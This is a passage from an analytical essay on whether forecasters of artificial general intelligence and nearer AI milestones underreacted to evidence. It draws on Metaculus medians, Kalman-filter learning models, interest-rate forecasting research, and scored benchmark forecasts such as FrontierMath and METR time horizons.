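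But the revisions became smaller only when measured in years. On this forecast, weakly general AI was about 20 years away in early 2022, just under 10 by 21 April, about five by 9 December and a little over two by late March 2023. The time remaining therefore halved in the spring of 2022, halved again by December and more than halved again by March. The revisions look like a large step followed by smaller ones in years, but a fairly steady decline as a share of the time remaining. Probabilities for a fixed date would avoid having to choose between these measures, but these sources give only medians.

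It is also unclear when the fall began. The writer gwern, commenting on the harder question, placed the turn in December 2021 and could not think of anything important enough to explain it. The best-known candidates, such as Google's language model PaLM, came out between February and May 2022, which would have been too late to start a fall that began in December. dsj replied that the data were too noisy to date the turn to a particular month, and also suggested that forecasters might have noticed early work on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning step by step.

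### Event windows around four releases

An event-window test compares forecasts from shortly before and after a particular piece of news. For each major AI release, researchers record the median forecast just before, about two weeks after, and three months after the release. The change between the first two medians is the immediate reaction, and the change between the last two is the follow-through. If forecasters underreact, the follow-through should usually go in the same direction as the immediate reaction. If they are rational, it should average zero. Researchers should choose the releases before looking at the forecasts, because the releases people remember may be the ones that came just before a large change.

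A single follow-through can mislead, because a rational forecast can drift one way while a small chance of a large reversal remains, as in the example of Macron's re-election. A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a LessWrong analysis, describes the same pattern in the shares of a takeover target, which rise gradually towards the offer price as the deal becomes less likely to collapse. Only an average over many releases could show whether forecasters had been too slow.

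The weakly general question has four windows. The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), cannot be used for GPT-3 because it opened on 23 August 2020, about three months after the announcement.

| Release | Median before | First median after | Later median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 2050 (early 2020) | 2032 (August 2020) | 2047 (October 2021) |
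| Chinchilla, PaLM and DALL-E 2, March–April 2022 | October 2042 (early 2022) | January 2032 (21 April) | January 2029 (19 June) |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 2028 (31 October) | October 2027 (9 December) | about mid-2025 (24 March 2023, after GPT-4) |
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | October 2027 (9 December 2022) | about mid-2025 (24 March) | December 2026 (January 2025) |

After GPT-3, the median forecast fell by 18 years and then rose most of the way back. This is the opposite of underreaction, but the evidence is weak. Only about 20 people had answered the question in early 2020, so a few new forecasts could have moved the median a long way. The first reading also came three months after the release, too late to separate the immediate reaction from any later adjustment.

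The spring of 2022 looks most like underreaction. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, called the April fall in the median the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history. It linked the fall to DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, and the language models PaLM and Chinchilla. The median came forward by nearly 11 years within about three weeks of the first of these releases. By 19 June it had come forward another three years, but it then stopped and slipped to March 2029 by early July. If those three further years were a delayed response to the April models, forecasters made nearly four fifths of the adjustment in the first few weeks and the rest within about two months.

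The further fall may instead have been a prompt response to Gato, a single model DeepMind announced in May 2022 that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm. Forecasters had good reason to take Gato seriously, because the Metaculus question asks for one system that can do several unrelated tasks.

The fall in April may also owe something to new forecasters. In a comment on Leong's 2022 post, Basil Halperin pointed out that the number of forecasters had grown from 284 to 354 in a month. If none of the original 284 changed their forecasts and all 70 newcomers gave dates earlier than the old median, the median would move to about the 38th percentile of the original forecasts, even without the extra weight that Metaculus gives to new forecasts. That could be a shift of one year or six, depending on how widely the original forecasters disagreed.

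ChatGPT hardly moved the median at first. On 9 December, nine days after its release, the median was less than a year and a half earlier than at the end of October, and perhaps only a few months earlier, since the October source gives just the year. By 24 March, it had moved more than two years earlier still. That could be a delayed response to ChatGPT, as people spent the winter using it, or a quick response to GPT-4, which had been released ten days before. We can't tell which from these readings, because none falls between 9 December and the release of GPT-4.

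Forecasters may have been reasonable even if they responded late to ChatGPT. An anonymous commenter under Leong's 2023 post rejected the argument that forecasters should have updated fully years earlier, when insiders were already using these models. Before the public could try them, the commenter wrote, news about AGI sounded as breathless as a cryptocurrency scam. On this view, most people got good evidence only when they could test a model themselves, and they responded to it within months.

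After GPT-4 the median moved later, reaching December 2026 by January 2025, so there is no sign that forecasters underreacted to GPT-4 and then kept moving their dates earlier to catch up. The later median is not strong evidence that they had overreacted earlier, though, because nearly two years without weakly general AI would push the date back anyway.

### What so short a series can detect

Nordhaus's test gives opposite results depending on where the series starts. The median was 2050 in early 2020, 2032 in August 2020, 2047 in October 2021, 2032 in April 2022, 2028 in October 2022 and 2025 in March 2023. The revisions are therefore −18, +15, −15, −4 and −3 years. Regressing each revision on the one before it, with no constant, gives a slope of about −0.5, a sign of reversal. Starting in October 2021 instead gives about +0.3, a sign of underreaction.

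Neither figure is a serious estimate. The readings are between five months and more than a year apart, and Colbourn chose 2032 and 2047 because they were a low and a high point, which exaggerates the reversals. But the change of sign shows how much a claim of underreaction depends on leaving out 2020 and 2021.

A complete record of the medians would help only somewhat, because four years contain just 16 quarterly revisions. With so few, the estimated correlation must reach about 0.5 to be statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. The test would detect a true correlation of 0.75, as in the example with k at 0.25, more often than not. But it would miss a true correlation of 0.5, similar to what Dovern and colleagues found for average growth forecasts, more than half the time. These figures assume that similar amounts of news arrive each quarter. One month in 2022 accounts for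 much of the movement in the Metaculus series, so the test is probably even weaker there.

Daily medians would show much more clearly how forecasters behaved in the weeks after ChatGPT's release, but there would still be only four windows, and two of them overlap.

Weather forecasting has the data needed to test for underreaction. In *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, Crosier (2026) compared a public forecast for seven American cities with prices on a betting market. The market was more accurate, so its price can stand in for B, the forecast that the evidence warrants. For each degree Fahrenheit between the two, the public forecast moved 0.042 degrees towards the market at its next hourly update. By its final bulletin, it had closed about 15% of the gap.

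Crosier could measure such a small adjustment because he had 112,491 observations, a better forecast to compare against, and a new temperature to check every day. AGI forecasters have no such benchmark, and even if their revisions had a true correlation of 0.5, reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 75 quarterly revisions, or nearly 19 years.

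## Rational learning about whether a trend will last

A forecaster who can't yet tell whether a burst of fast progress will last may rationally move her AGI date earlier each year it continues, just as she would if she were giving the news too little weight.

### Four fast years in a row

Suppose she sees a 20% chance that fast progress lasts and AGI arrives in 2032, and an 80% chance that it fades and AGI arrives in 2060. She thinks any given year has an 80% chance of being fast if fast progress is going to last, and a 40% chance if it is going to fade, because even a fading trend has some fast years.

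A fast year is twice as likely if progress will last as if it won't, so each one doubles her odds that it will. Four in a row raise those odds from 1:4 to 4:1, or from a 20% probability to 80%, and move her mean date for AGI from 2054 to 2038.

| Year | Probability before the year | Chance she gives a fast year | Probability after a fast year | Probability after a slow year | Mean date after a fast year |
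|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 48% | 33% | 8% | 2051 |
| 2 | 33% | 53% | 50% | 14% | 2046 |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 67% | 25% | 2041 |
| 4 | 67% | 67% | 80% | 40% | 2038 |

Before each year, the expected change in her probability was zero. At the start, she gave a fast year a 48% chance (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4). The weighted average of her two possible new probabilities is 0.48 × 33% + 0.52 × 8% = 20%, the same as her starting probability. The same is true of the other rows. She also gave four fast years in a row about a one in ten chance.

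Her forecast drifts upward because fast progress is going to last, which she has no way of knowing. In the first year, her probability rises by about 8 points on average if progress is going to last and falls by about 2 points if it is going to fade. She thinks fading is four times as likely, so she expects no change on average. But only one of these outcomes happens, and someone looking back after progress has lasted will see a forecaster who was always behind.

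Her median date would show little of this. It would stay at 2060 until the third year, when her probability passed 50%, and then jump to 2032.

### How much weight to give a fast year

In reality, progress comes in all speeds, and a forecaster has to estimate the underlying trend from noisy yearly figures. The best way to do this, under standard assumptions, is to correct the old estimate by a share of each surprise:

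new estimate = old estimate + K × (this year's growth − old estimate)

The weight K equals U / (U + N), where U is the variance of her uncertainty about the trend and N is the variance of the noise in a single year. Statisticians call this procedure a Kalman filter.

Suppose she thinks an index of AI capability grows by 8 points a year, and this year it grows by 15. If U and N are equal, K is 0.5 and she raises her estimate to 11.5. If she thinks N is four times U, K is 0.2 and she raises it only to 9.4.

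With K still at 0.5, another two years of 15-point growth would raise her estimate from 11.5 to 13.25 and then to about 14.1. If growth instead fell back to 8, her estimate would drop to 9.75 and then to about 8.9. As long as she is right about how often such changes last, her revisions are uncorrelated when both kinds of case are pooled. Someone who studied only the changes that lasted would find a positive correlation and might call it underreaction.

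The equation looks like the partial adjustment model, in which the forecaster adjusts less than the evidence warrants. But here the evidence warrants an estimate of 11.5, because some fast years are flukes.

Economists faced this problem when American productivity growth slowed in the 1970s and sped up in the 1990s. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (2004) found that a simple Kalman filter, using only the data available at the time, described their long-run forecasts extremely well. They evidently learned in roughly this way, though the good fit doesn't prove that they gave new data the right weight.

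### Interest-rate forecasts that looked biased

The usual tests for underreaction assume that a rational forecaster already knows how the variable she is forecasting behaves. *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) drops that assumption. It studies professional forecasts of the interest rate on three-month US government debt from 1981 to 2019. Forecasters overestimated the rate a year ahead by 0.7 percentage points on average, and their errors tended to repeat. When they revised their forecasts for three quarters ahead, the remaining error was on average 0.62 times the revision and in the same direction, a pattern economists usually read as underreaction.

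Farmer and colleagues then simulated a forecaster who updates her beliefs exactly by the rules of probability. She knows that some changes in the rate are lasting and others temporary, but has to learn how large each kind is and how quickly the temporary ones fade. In 1951 she thinks lasting changes account for only about 9% of the variance of new shocks, and temporary changes fade by half within eight months.

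They gave her the actual interest rates from 1951 onwards. Rates climbed until the early 1980s and then fell for decades, but she kept expecting them to return to roughly normal levels. She overestimated the rate a year ahead by 0.5 percentage points on average, and her remaining errors were 0.89 times her revisions, with a standard error of 0.42. By the usual tests she was biased in much the same way as the professionals, although she had made no errors of reasoning.

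Farmer and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew how long changes really lasted. Simulated forecasters who started out believing that changes were more short-lived than they were appeared to underreact, with errors averaging 0.41 times their revisions. Those who started out believing that changes lasted longer than they did appeared to overreact, with errors averaging −0.53 times their revisions. When initial beliefs centred on the truth, the average was 0.01 times.

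Learning was also very slow. After almost 70 years of quarterly data, the forecasters who had expected changes to be short-lived still greatly underestimated how long they last. One reason is that a long rise in interest rates could come from lasting changes or from passing ones that fade slowly, and it takes decades of data to tell them apart. Forecasters couldn't learn faster by studying their past errors, because they were already using all the data as well as they could.

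An AGI forecaster in 2020 who thought that bursts of AI progress usually fade was in a similar position. If this burst lasted, her forecasts would show the same signs of underreaction. Rational learning doesn't explain every slow forecast, though. Farmer and colleagues note that people learn quickly about patterns that repeat often, such as the weather, so rational learning would be a poor explanation for the sluggish temperature forecasts that Crosier studied.

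### How learning differs from underreaction

A slow year is the most useful test. After four fast years, the forecaster in the first example expects AGI in 2038. A slow fifth year would lower her probability that progress will last from 80% to 57% and delay her expected date by six years, to 2044.

A sluggish forecaster might close only a quarter of the gap between her date and the warranted one each year. After the four fast years, her date has only moved to 2046. The slow year moves the warranted date to 2044, which is still earlier than hers, so she moves her forecast about six months earlier despite the bad news.

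More generally, a rational learner responds only to surprises, and to each one only once. If forecasters published their expectations for next year's AI progress along with their AGI dates, researchers could calculate each year's surprise and check whether last year's surprise still predicted this year's revision. It should if the forecaster is sluggish, but not if the forecaster is a rational learner.

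A learner's revisions should also shrink as she becomes surer whether the trend will last. If the fast years continued, the forecaster in the example would move her date 2.5 years earlier in the fifth year, then 1.5, 0.8 and 0.4 years earlier in the next three. By then she expects fast years, so she learns little from another one. Shrinking revisions are weaker evidence of learning than a change of direction after a slow year, because a sluggish forecaster's revisions also shrink as she catches up. And if the trend can change again, a learner's revisions may never stop.

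None of these tests detects a forecaster who gives each piece of news too little weight and never revisits it, like the participants in Edwards's poker-chip experiment. Suppose she agrees that a fast year is twice as likely if progress will last, but multiplies her odds by only 1.4 instead of 2. After a slow year, she divides them by 1.7 instead of 3. Four fast years raise her probability that progress will last from 20% to 50%, when they should raise it to 80%.

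A perfectly rational forecaster could make almost the same forecasts if she thought a fast year had a 70% chance if progress lasts and a 50% chance if it fades. She too would multiply her odds that progress will last by 1.4 after a fast year and divide them by about 1.7 after a slow one. Nobody could distinguish the two forecasters from their AGI forecasts, however long the record. One would have to ask each of them how likely a fast year is in either case.

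### Whether a suitable prior can excuse any path

A forecaster's prior is what she believes before the news arrives. The obvious objection to rational learning as an explanation is that almost any series of forecasts can be made to look rational after the fact if we are free to choose the prior.

The work on interest rates is open to this criticism. Farmer and colleagues searched for the initial beliefs that best reproduced the apparent biases. They did the same for economic growth forecasts by the Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress. Those forecasts showed overreaction instead, four and five years ahead, and the method reproduced that too. An explanation that can fit both underreaction and overreaction needs an independent check on the initial beliefs.

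The yield on British government bonds never rose above 6% between 1727 and 1951, even during the Napoleonic Wars, so a forecaster in 1951 had good reason to think that large changes in interest rates would pass. When Farmer and colleagues gave their simulated forecaster much vaguer initial beliefs, her errors were about the same size, so her original prior wasn't an obvious mistake.

AI has no comparable record. The closest is the 2060 forecast from the 2022 AI Impacts survey. The survey took place before ChatGPT, so nobody invented the belief in a late date afterwards to excuse slow forecasts. But the date doesn't show how likely the researchers thought progress was to stay fast, or how they would have interpreted a year of fast progress.

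The balance between movement and uncertainty that Augenblick and Rabin proved also limits how much movement a rational forecaster should expect, whatever her prior. If she starts at 20%, she should expect her squared revisions to add up to no more than 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8), however long she keeps forecasting. If she then swings between 20% and 80% five times, each swing adds 0.36 (0.6²), for a total of 1.8. She can't have given that much movement more than a 9% chance (0.16 / 1.8), or her expected total would have been above 0.16.

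The limit does little to detect a steady drift. Going from 20% to 80% over the four fast years produces a total of only 0.09. The limit would detect a forecaster who repeatedly became too confident in the trend and then lost that confidence, but AGI forecasts after 2020 mostly moved in one direction.

A better safeguard is for forecasters to publish in advance how likely they think a fast year is in each case, and what date they would give after a fast or a slow year. They would then have much less room to choose a convenient prior later. Published AGI series generally record only the date or the probability.

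### The acceleration of 2024

For AI, the best-known measure of whether a year was fast is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines AI models' scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the scores, so it can compare models that took different tests. Going from 140 to 150 on the index raises the expected score from 25% to 72% on the ARC-AGI benchmark and from 39% to 59% on the WeirdML benchmark.

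Epoch fixes the scale of its index by setting the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so any acceleration comes from the scores. But a point on the index isn't a natural unit like a metre, so a different scale could show a different change in speed.

The index barely rose for almost a year. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next model to set a record, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 in February 2024. Rational learners should have moved their AGI dates later over that period. The Metaculus medians quoted earlier can't show whether forecasters did this, because none dates from early 2024, just before progress sped up.

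Progress then sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two connected straight lines to the record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The fit was best when the lines met on 8 April 2024. The index grew by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

Those figures are uncertain, since only 17 models set records over the four years. Epoch's 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and its interval for the date of the break is March 2023 to August 2024. The data favour a break over a single straight line by a factor of 5.7. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely would therefore put the probability of a break at 85%, but she would have needed data up to the end of 2025 to reach that figure.

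A forecaster in early 2025 had much less evidence. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that these models brought both a one-off jump in performance and a faster trend afterwards. To forecast well, one had to know how much of the improvement came from each. By the end of March 2025, only three reasoning models had set a record on the index, too few to separate the two effects.

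There were good reasons to expect the faster progress to fade. According to 80,000 Hours, more than two-thirds of the improvement came from giving models more time to think. Companies could increase thinking time from almost nothing to a minute, but there weren't enough computer chips to go from one minute to 100 for ordinary use. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) similarly argues that gains from reasoning may soon level off and that exponential progress would then need new breakthroughs. But 80,000 Hours also points out that AI companies have repeatedly found something new to scale up when an old method ran out.

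The faster trend lasted at least until the middle of 2026. In data that Epoch collected on 1 September, records set by reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier models. A careful forecaster could still doubt how general the acceleration was. Epoch's April report found it in three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check the answers. The pace may also have changed again. Globaia reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. Farmer and colleagues point out that repeated changes of this kind would keep forecasters learning for much longer.

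Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would continue or progress would return to its old pace. His forecasts were often halfway between the two, so they predicted progress that was too slow. He says he had corrected this by the end of 2025.

When K is 0.5, the Kalman filter puts the forecast halfway between the old trend and the faster one. On Epoch's index, that is about 12 points a year, which is 3.6 too low if the faster trend lasts and 3.6 too high if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the two outcomes equally likely will be wrong either way, but has no reason to expect an error in one direction more than the other.

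But it doesn't explain all of Todd's errors. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025. If scores had followed the general index, a halfway forecast would have been about four months late, and his was at least a year late. Progress in mathematics may have been unusually fast, but Todd also admits to a plain mistake about benchmark scores. He had been thinking of a rise from 2% to 4% as more like one from 10% to 12%, and had not fully appreciated that, at a steady pace, it is the same size as one from 10% to 20%.

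Todd's account also affects how to count forecasting errors from this period. Forecasts of mathematics scores, programming scores and company revenue all depended partly on whether the faster trend would last. A forecaster who wrongly guessed that it wouldn't would have been too low on most of them, so a dozen misses could come from one reasonable guess.

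## Forecast errors on AI milestones that have been settled

The same kinds of people who forecast AGI, and sometimes the same individuals, have forecast nearer milestones such as benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue. Many of those forecasts can now be checked against what happened.

Suppose a group expects AI to score 30% on a benchmark next year, then sees a strong new model and raises its forecast to 40%. The score will on average end up above 40% if the group underreacted to the model, and below 40% if hype made it overreact. To identify either bias, we need to know the revision as well as the error, because a group that had forecast 30% all along could have been too low simply out of pessimism. Most published scorings give only one forecast and the outcome, so they are better evidence of whether forecasters were too high or too low than of why.

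### Surprises from language models

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI's scores on several benchmarks in each of the next four summers. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition math problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level. On the forecasting platform Hypermind, the forecast for MATH in 2022 was 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%.

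In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) checked whether forecasters had learned from their earlier errors. His own July 2022 forecasts for the following summer were close. The MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th. Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were close on MATH but far too low on MMLU, for the second year running. At one point their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt thought combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

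After the same shock, one crowd seemed slow to update its forecasts, while another did not. A participant suspected that Hypermind's traders were less informed and that showing them the current score lowered their forecasts. He also wondered whether some forecasts had gone a year without an update.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts and superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters had put the probability of the results AI achieved on MATH, MMLU and the reading benchmark QuALITY at 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, while experts in the field had put it at 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.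 AI also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost about $4 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. A general reluctance to forecast change is therefore a poor explanation for their errors on AI.

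An older set of Metaculus questions gives weak evidence in the opposite direction. On 41 questions about whether an AI development would happen by a given date, the forecasts implied that about 17 would come true, and 11 did. If the forecast probabilities were right and the questions were independent, a result that low had about a 2.5% chance. But the typical question ran for only 77 days, and some forecasts missed because nobody had attempted the task. On another 16 questions with numerical answers, progress was faster than forecast on eight and slower on eight.

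Metaculus also had 41 questions about when an event would happen. Seven had settled, six of them earlier than forecast. This is not strong evidence that the forecasts were too late, because these questions settle when the event happens, so the first to settle would mostly be early even if the forecasts were good.

### Mostly accurate medians for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI scored the 421 participants' forecasts.

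| Question | Latest figure when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
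| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Half of these forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. If hype had influenced them, their benchmark forecasts should have been too high. Of the five benchmark forecasts, two were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high.

Forecasters did much worse on revenue, partly because they worked from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even if they had tripled the correct figure, as the more optimistic of them might have, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold.

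The FrontierMath question also offers a rare chance to compare forecasts made before and after new evidence. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards, so forecasters moved in the right direction but slightly too far. Some of the overshoot may come from the testing, because the 25% was OpenAI's own figure. Epoch AI, whose tests settled the question, measured o3 at about 19%.

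### The expert panel and the progress of 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. Its panel has 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public.

The experts' median forecasts for the best FrontierMath score were 31% for the end of 2025, 55% for 2027 and 75% for 2030. The public's medians were 27%, 38% and 50%. The experts answered months after the AI Digest respondents, but their 2025 forecast was further from the 40.7% that AI reached. One possible reason is that the panel's organisers gave them 19% as the current score instead of OpenAI's higher figure.

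The longer-range forecasts were off by much more. According to Todd, AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, but the median expert had given only a 25% chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030. Traders in a small play-money market, *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, came closer. They gave AI a 16% chance of first reaching 80% in 2025 and a 41% chance of doing so in 2026.

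*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a late 2025 survey in which the median expert expected a score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. It solved only five of 15 problems, so one lucky solution would have raised its score by nearly seven points. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025, perhaps from a different set of problems.

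Revenue also beat the forecasts again. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they had reached $100 billion by July.

The largest miss was in pure mathematics. The median researcher in AI Impacts' 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If the researchers thought the chance was the same every year, a median of 2054 implies that they put the chance of a solution by then at about 4%.

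The panel's error was smaller. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Many of the forecasters who gave low probabilities pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, so not all the low forecasts were judgments about what AI could do.

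### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI progress in human working time. It gives AI agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks. The method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is to fit a curve to each agent's results, which one can write as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, p(t) is the agent's chance of completing it, and b is how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance is 80%. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to METR results reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Both figures measure how long the tasks take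 skilled people, and agents usually finish several times faster.

In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR published an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. The increase from the earlier record was more than four fifths of the increase implied by the experts' median forecast for the end of the year.

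Todd dates that result to April, so the model may already have existed when the survey opened. In that case, part of the panel's error was about what existing models could already do. METR needs at least a week or two to test a model, so a forecaster who relies on its published results will always be a little behind.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) comes closer to the pattern that underreaction predicts. In January, Cotra forecast the 50% horizon for the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but progress seemed to have sped up, so she raised her median to 24. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, more than double the record she had started from, and by March she expected more than 100 hours by December. Her January revision was in the right direction but too small. However, this is one revision by one forecaster, and horizons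 this long are hard to measure. The 95% interval for the new model ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Doubling the time horizon is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This can't explain the panel's forecast errors, because the rise from 1.5 hours to 3.1 lies outside that range.

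The human completion times used to calculate the horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in these times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but would hardly change the doubling time. Such an error matters less for scoring forecasts than its size suggests, because the panel was predicting METR's published number and had seen earlier numbers with the same bias.

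### Why a list of slow forecasts proves less than it seems to

By late 2026, most of the well-known forecasts that missed had underestimated the pace of progress. But many of these errors share a cause, as Todd's did. If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening, which would be damning. If the easier three were certain to happen whenever AI won Olympiad gold, the chance would be 2.3%, or about one in 43, which is still a bad miss.

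People who score long-range forecasts early will also find mostly ones that were too slow, as with the Metaculus questions about dates. Events in 2026 can show that a forecast for 2030 was too slow, but nobody can show that it was too fast until 2030. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high, but he could not yet count it as a miss in October. The forecasts for the end of 2025 avoid this problem because their deadline has passed, and their errors were much more balanced.

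Some people also predicted milestones too early. Murphy and colleagues quote Elon Musk as writing in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company was close to solving a Millennium problem, within a year or a year and a half. OpenAI published its solution about 20 months later. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months. Hype would produce such errors, though people who raise money for AI also have a reason to sound optimistic.

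Forecasters with less of a commercial stake made similar errors. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* of having seen fairly compelling arguments that AI might reach a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached little more than a quarter of that. A commenter on tdo's post noted that *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, put the 80% horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025. The record was still 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. However, even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. The scenario's leading company earned $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

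### From benchmark errors to AGI dates

How far a surprise on a benchmark should move an AGI date depends on what the forecaster thinks AGI requires beyond that benchmark. People who underestimated progress on benchmarks therefore did not necessarily put AGI too late.

The same error on a milestone can be consistent with three different revisions to an AGI forecast. Suppose that in 2025 a forecaster expected AI to master FrontierMath in 2030 and AGI to follow 15 years later, in 2045. Suppose AI then masters FrontierMath in 2026. If she still expects the remaining work to take 15 years, her AGI date moves to 2041. If she decides that everything is going five times as fast as she thought, the 15 years shrink to three and her date moves to 2029. If she concludes only that such tests were easier for AI than she had assumed, she can leave her date at 2045.

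Forecasters choose benchmarks because a computer or a panel of judges can score them, and AI companies can most easily train their models on that kind of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. For that update, METR added tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Forecasters who predicted that AGI would arrive late because they expected AI to lack judgement have not yet had to give up that reason.

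The 2022 tournament gives weak evidence that forecasts of benchmark results are related to forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. In Hadshar's summary, the superforecasters' median date for an "advanced AI" that could pass a long Turing test and several other tests was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. The superforecasters had also given lower probabilities to the benchmark results than the experts had. But with only two groups to compare, this could easily be a coincidence.

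Comparisons between individuals give even less support. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but their forecasts were no more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between accuracy on the tournament's settled questions and beliefs about long-term risks, including those from AI.

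The wording of the AGI question can also matter more than any benchmark. Superforecasters in the tournament gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed. In a later survey, which more of them answered, they gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 there would be AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the economy to a similar degree.

### The data a proper test needs

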